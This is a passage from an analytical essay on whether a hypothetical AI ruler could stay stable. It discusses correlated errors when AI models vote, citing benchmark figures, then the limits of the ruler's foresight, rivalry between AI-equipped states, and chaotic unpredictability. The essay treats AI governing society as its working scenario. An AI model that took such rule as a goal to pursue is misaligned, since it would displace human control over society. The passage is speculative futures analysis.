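Shared errors already weaken votes among AI models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so on about 14 percent the vote was wrong even though some model was right. If 15 models had each been right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, a majority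 would have been right more than 99 percent of the time.

These results are a limited guide to an AI ruler. The models answered test questions alone, without gathering evidence or debating, and some shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. Shared wrong answers can also become rarer even as models' errors become more correlated. If two models are both wrong on 5 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, they share a wrong answer on 3 percent of all questions. If better models are both wrong on 1 percent and agree on 90 percent of those, the figure is 0.9 percent. But the tests compared models from different companies, and copies of one system would probably have even more in common. A ruler could build administrators with different designs to reduce shared errors, though they would be harder to keep to a single goal.

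### How much could a ruler foresee?

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent ruler would foresee all these forces and deal with them. It could store food before a drought, limit private fortunes while they were small and repair its finances before a crisis. The objection has some merit, since many past rulers failed at such tasks because they noticed too late or had officials who blocked reform.

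Foresight can prevent decline only if a solution exists, the ruler can carry it out and the ruler wants to. The first condition fails for physical limits. Foresight can help a ruler use energy more carefully, but it cannot create more of it. The condition may also fail when rivals have AI of similar quality. If two states both foresee that one will overtake the other, at most one of them can get the outcome it wants. They might agree to share power, but the leader would then be accepting relative decline in exchange for safety. Foresight works best against slow problems that the ruler can observe and control, such as soil exhaustion or an overgrown bureaucracy.

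Sceptics may object that nobody can predict or steer a complex society well enough for any of this. Small differences can have large effects, as Ben-Menahem's account of contingency implies. If the error in a forecast doubles every year, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only ten years. A society with many AI systems might be harder to predict than a human one, because the ruler would have to anticipate minds about as capable as its own. Faster technological change would also leave less time to learn from mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Robert Kennedy's belief that the American government would have taken a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis with only a day to decide.

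A ruler can often govern without the detailed forecasts that the sceptics assume it needs. A government can fill its granaries without knowing the year of the next drought, and it can change a tax every month as results come in. Finnveden and colleagues treat the weather and the exact DNA of future people as unpredictable even for a very well-informed observer, yet they think an institution could be stable. Unpredictability matters more when a decision is hard to reverse, such as letting settlers leave for another star, or when a danger arrives faster than the ruler can respond, such as an attack on every copy of the AI at once.
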